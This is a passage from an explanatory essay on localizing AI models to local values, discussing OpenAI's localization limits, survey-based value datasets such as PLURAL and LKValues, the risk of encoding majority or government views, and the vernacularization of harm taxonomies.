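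Some of those limits apply to every deployment. OpenAI says it will not let its models enable severe harms, including terrorism, persecution and mass surveillance. It also rules out using them for large-scale manipulation or exclusion, or to undermine human autonomy or participation in civic life. For its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, it also promises that localization may change the language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user what type of information is missing and why.

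The first public example is a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, which uses the local curriculum and teaching methods. OpenAI reported no results in its announcement. A curriculum is fairly easy to adapt to because it mostly supplies facts about what pupils need to learn and when. Estonian and American teachers may disagree about how much help a student should get with an essay, but both want algebra answers to be correct.

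The policy gives less guidance about the arranged match. Advice to talk to an uncle before refusing is a matter of neither tone nor fact. If localization can change only tone, an Indian version would still recommend refusing, but more politely. Yet OpenAI also says that local relevance includes reflecting cultural norms and values, which could justify advising a talk with the uncle first. The rule on autonomy might conflict with that advice if OpenAI applied it to family pressure, but its examples concern large-scale misuse of AI.

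The two positions conflict in Varshney's example of the doctor. A community might want a medical chatbot to hide a grave diagnosis from a patient and tell the family instead. Under OpenAI's rule, ChatGPT could break the news gently but couldn't replace it with something false. The positions conflict less over persecution or mass murder, since a tradition that includes duties common to everyone can accept some rules that have no exceptions.

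### Majorities, governments and averages

A model that matches a society's opinions can end up endorsing harm. In one of the polls Agarwal and colleagues used, 53% of Indians said military rule would be a good way to govern the country, compared with 17% of Americans. Sarvam-M assigned a 98% probability to the answer "very bad". By the study's measure, this fails to reflect Indian opinion, but many Indians would welcome the model's answer.

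The PLURAL researchers chose not to correct such views. If a respondent said that men should have more right to a job than women, the dataset contains replies defending that position. If 60% of a country's respondents agreed, DPO with the researchers' penalty for drift would in theory train a model that began evenly split to express the majority's view 98% of the time. A woman who asked the model whether to compete with a man for a job would almost never hear the view held by the other 40%.

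The models' scores on gender equality hardly changed. The researchers suggest that Llama's existing safety training may have limited the effect of the new data. If so, a general rule was already overriding local opinion, though nobody had decided that it should in those countries.

Varshney's argument implies that a foreign company has no right to decide which local majorities to overrule. That objection is weaker when people inside the society want the same protection. The 40% in this example did not get their belief in equal rights from the developer, and by adopting a rule that protects them, the developer sides with one local group against another. But it still has to justify choosing that side, and the fact that the rule is its own is not enough.

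Governments pose a related problem, because the client for a localized model is often a government. Varshney acknowledges that Hindu nationalists have used arguments against colonialism to justify vigilante attacks and laws aimed at Muslims. A ruling party could likewise describe censorship as respect for national values. Under OpenAI's promise to disclose omissions, users would at least know that something is missing, but they still wouldn't have the information. The policy also doesn't cover what happens if a law forbids the notice too.

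A survey gives some protection against a government that claims to speak for everyone. Sri Lanka has no single official statement of national values, so *LKValues* (2026) surveyed people in Sinhala, Tamil and English and kept 40 values that a majority endorsed. It then built training and test data in Sinhala and English, but not in Tamil. A majority threshold can also hide a division between communities. If one group makes up 75% of respondents and 70% of its members endorse a value, that value passes with 52.5% even if nobody outside the group endorses it.

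National averages also hide how much citizens differ. Yao and colleagues compared groups defined by age, gender, region and ethnicity within their four Asian societies. The average difference between groups in the same society was 0.306 on their measure, nearly as large as the 0.354 between societies. Small groups give noisier averages, which somewhat inflates the first figure. Even so, different groups within a country may need different defaults almost as much as different countries do.

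The right balance also varies by subject. Across the four societies, people gave conformity somewhat more weight than self-direction on questions of law and social justice, but on personal life choices they gave self-direction about three times the weight of conformity. A developer who made a model deferential on every subject because it was for East Asia would therefore misrepresent many people there.

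### Reworking the list of harms

*Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety* (Kennedy and Vargas Campos, 2024) proposes a middle course. It borrows the idea of vernacularization from the legal anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who studied how communities take up human rights. In vernacularization, a community takes the principles it finds useful and reworks them to fit its own life, whereas in translation, specialists find local words for a finished doctrine.

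For AI, this would mean starting from a general list of harms, such as discrimination, misinformation and malicious use, and having the people affected redefine each one. Kennedy and Vargas Campos work through the example of misinformation in schools. The general definition covers false or misleading content that gives people false beliefs. Their school version also includes plausible material based on reasoning that experts have rejected, as well as damage to the trust between pupils and teachers. It also considers who will be blamed, since parents may hold the teacher responsible when a chatbot teaches a class something false.

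The example illustrates a possible result but doesn't test the process. Two researchers produced it from academic writing on education, and no group of pupils or teachers revised the list. They also admit that the process takes time, money and trained staff, and that communities with bad experiences of research may refuse to take part. The African safety test described earlier was a step in this direction, but it involved consulting only two experts, far short of whole communities.

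General lists would remain in place for law and policy, so a local group could add caste insults without deleting racial ones. This is easier for a developer to accept than letting each society write its own rules from scratch. It also suits cases where the general rule is sound but incomplete. But additions can also cause harm. A community might list criticism of its religion, or advice to a gay teenager, as a danger the model should protect people from. Someone would then have to decide whether to keep the addition, and the teenager may have had no say in proposing it.
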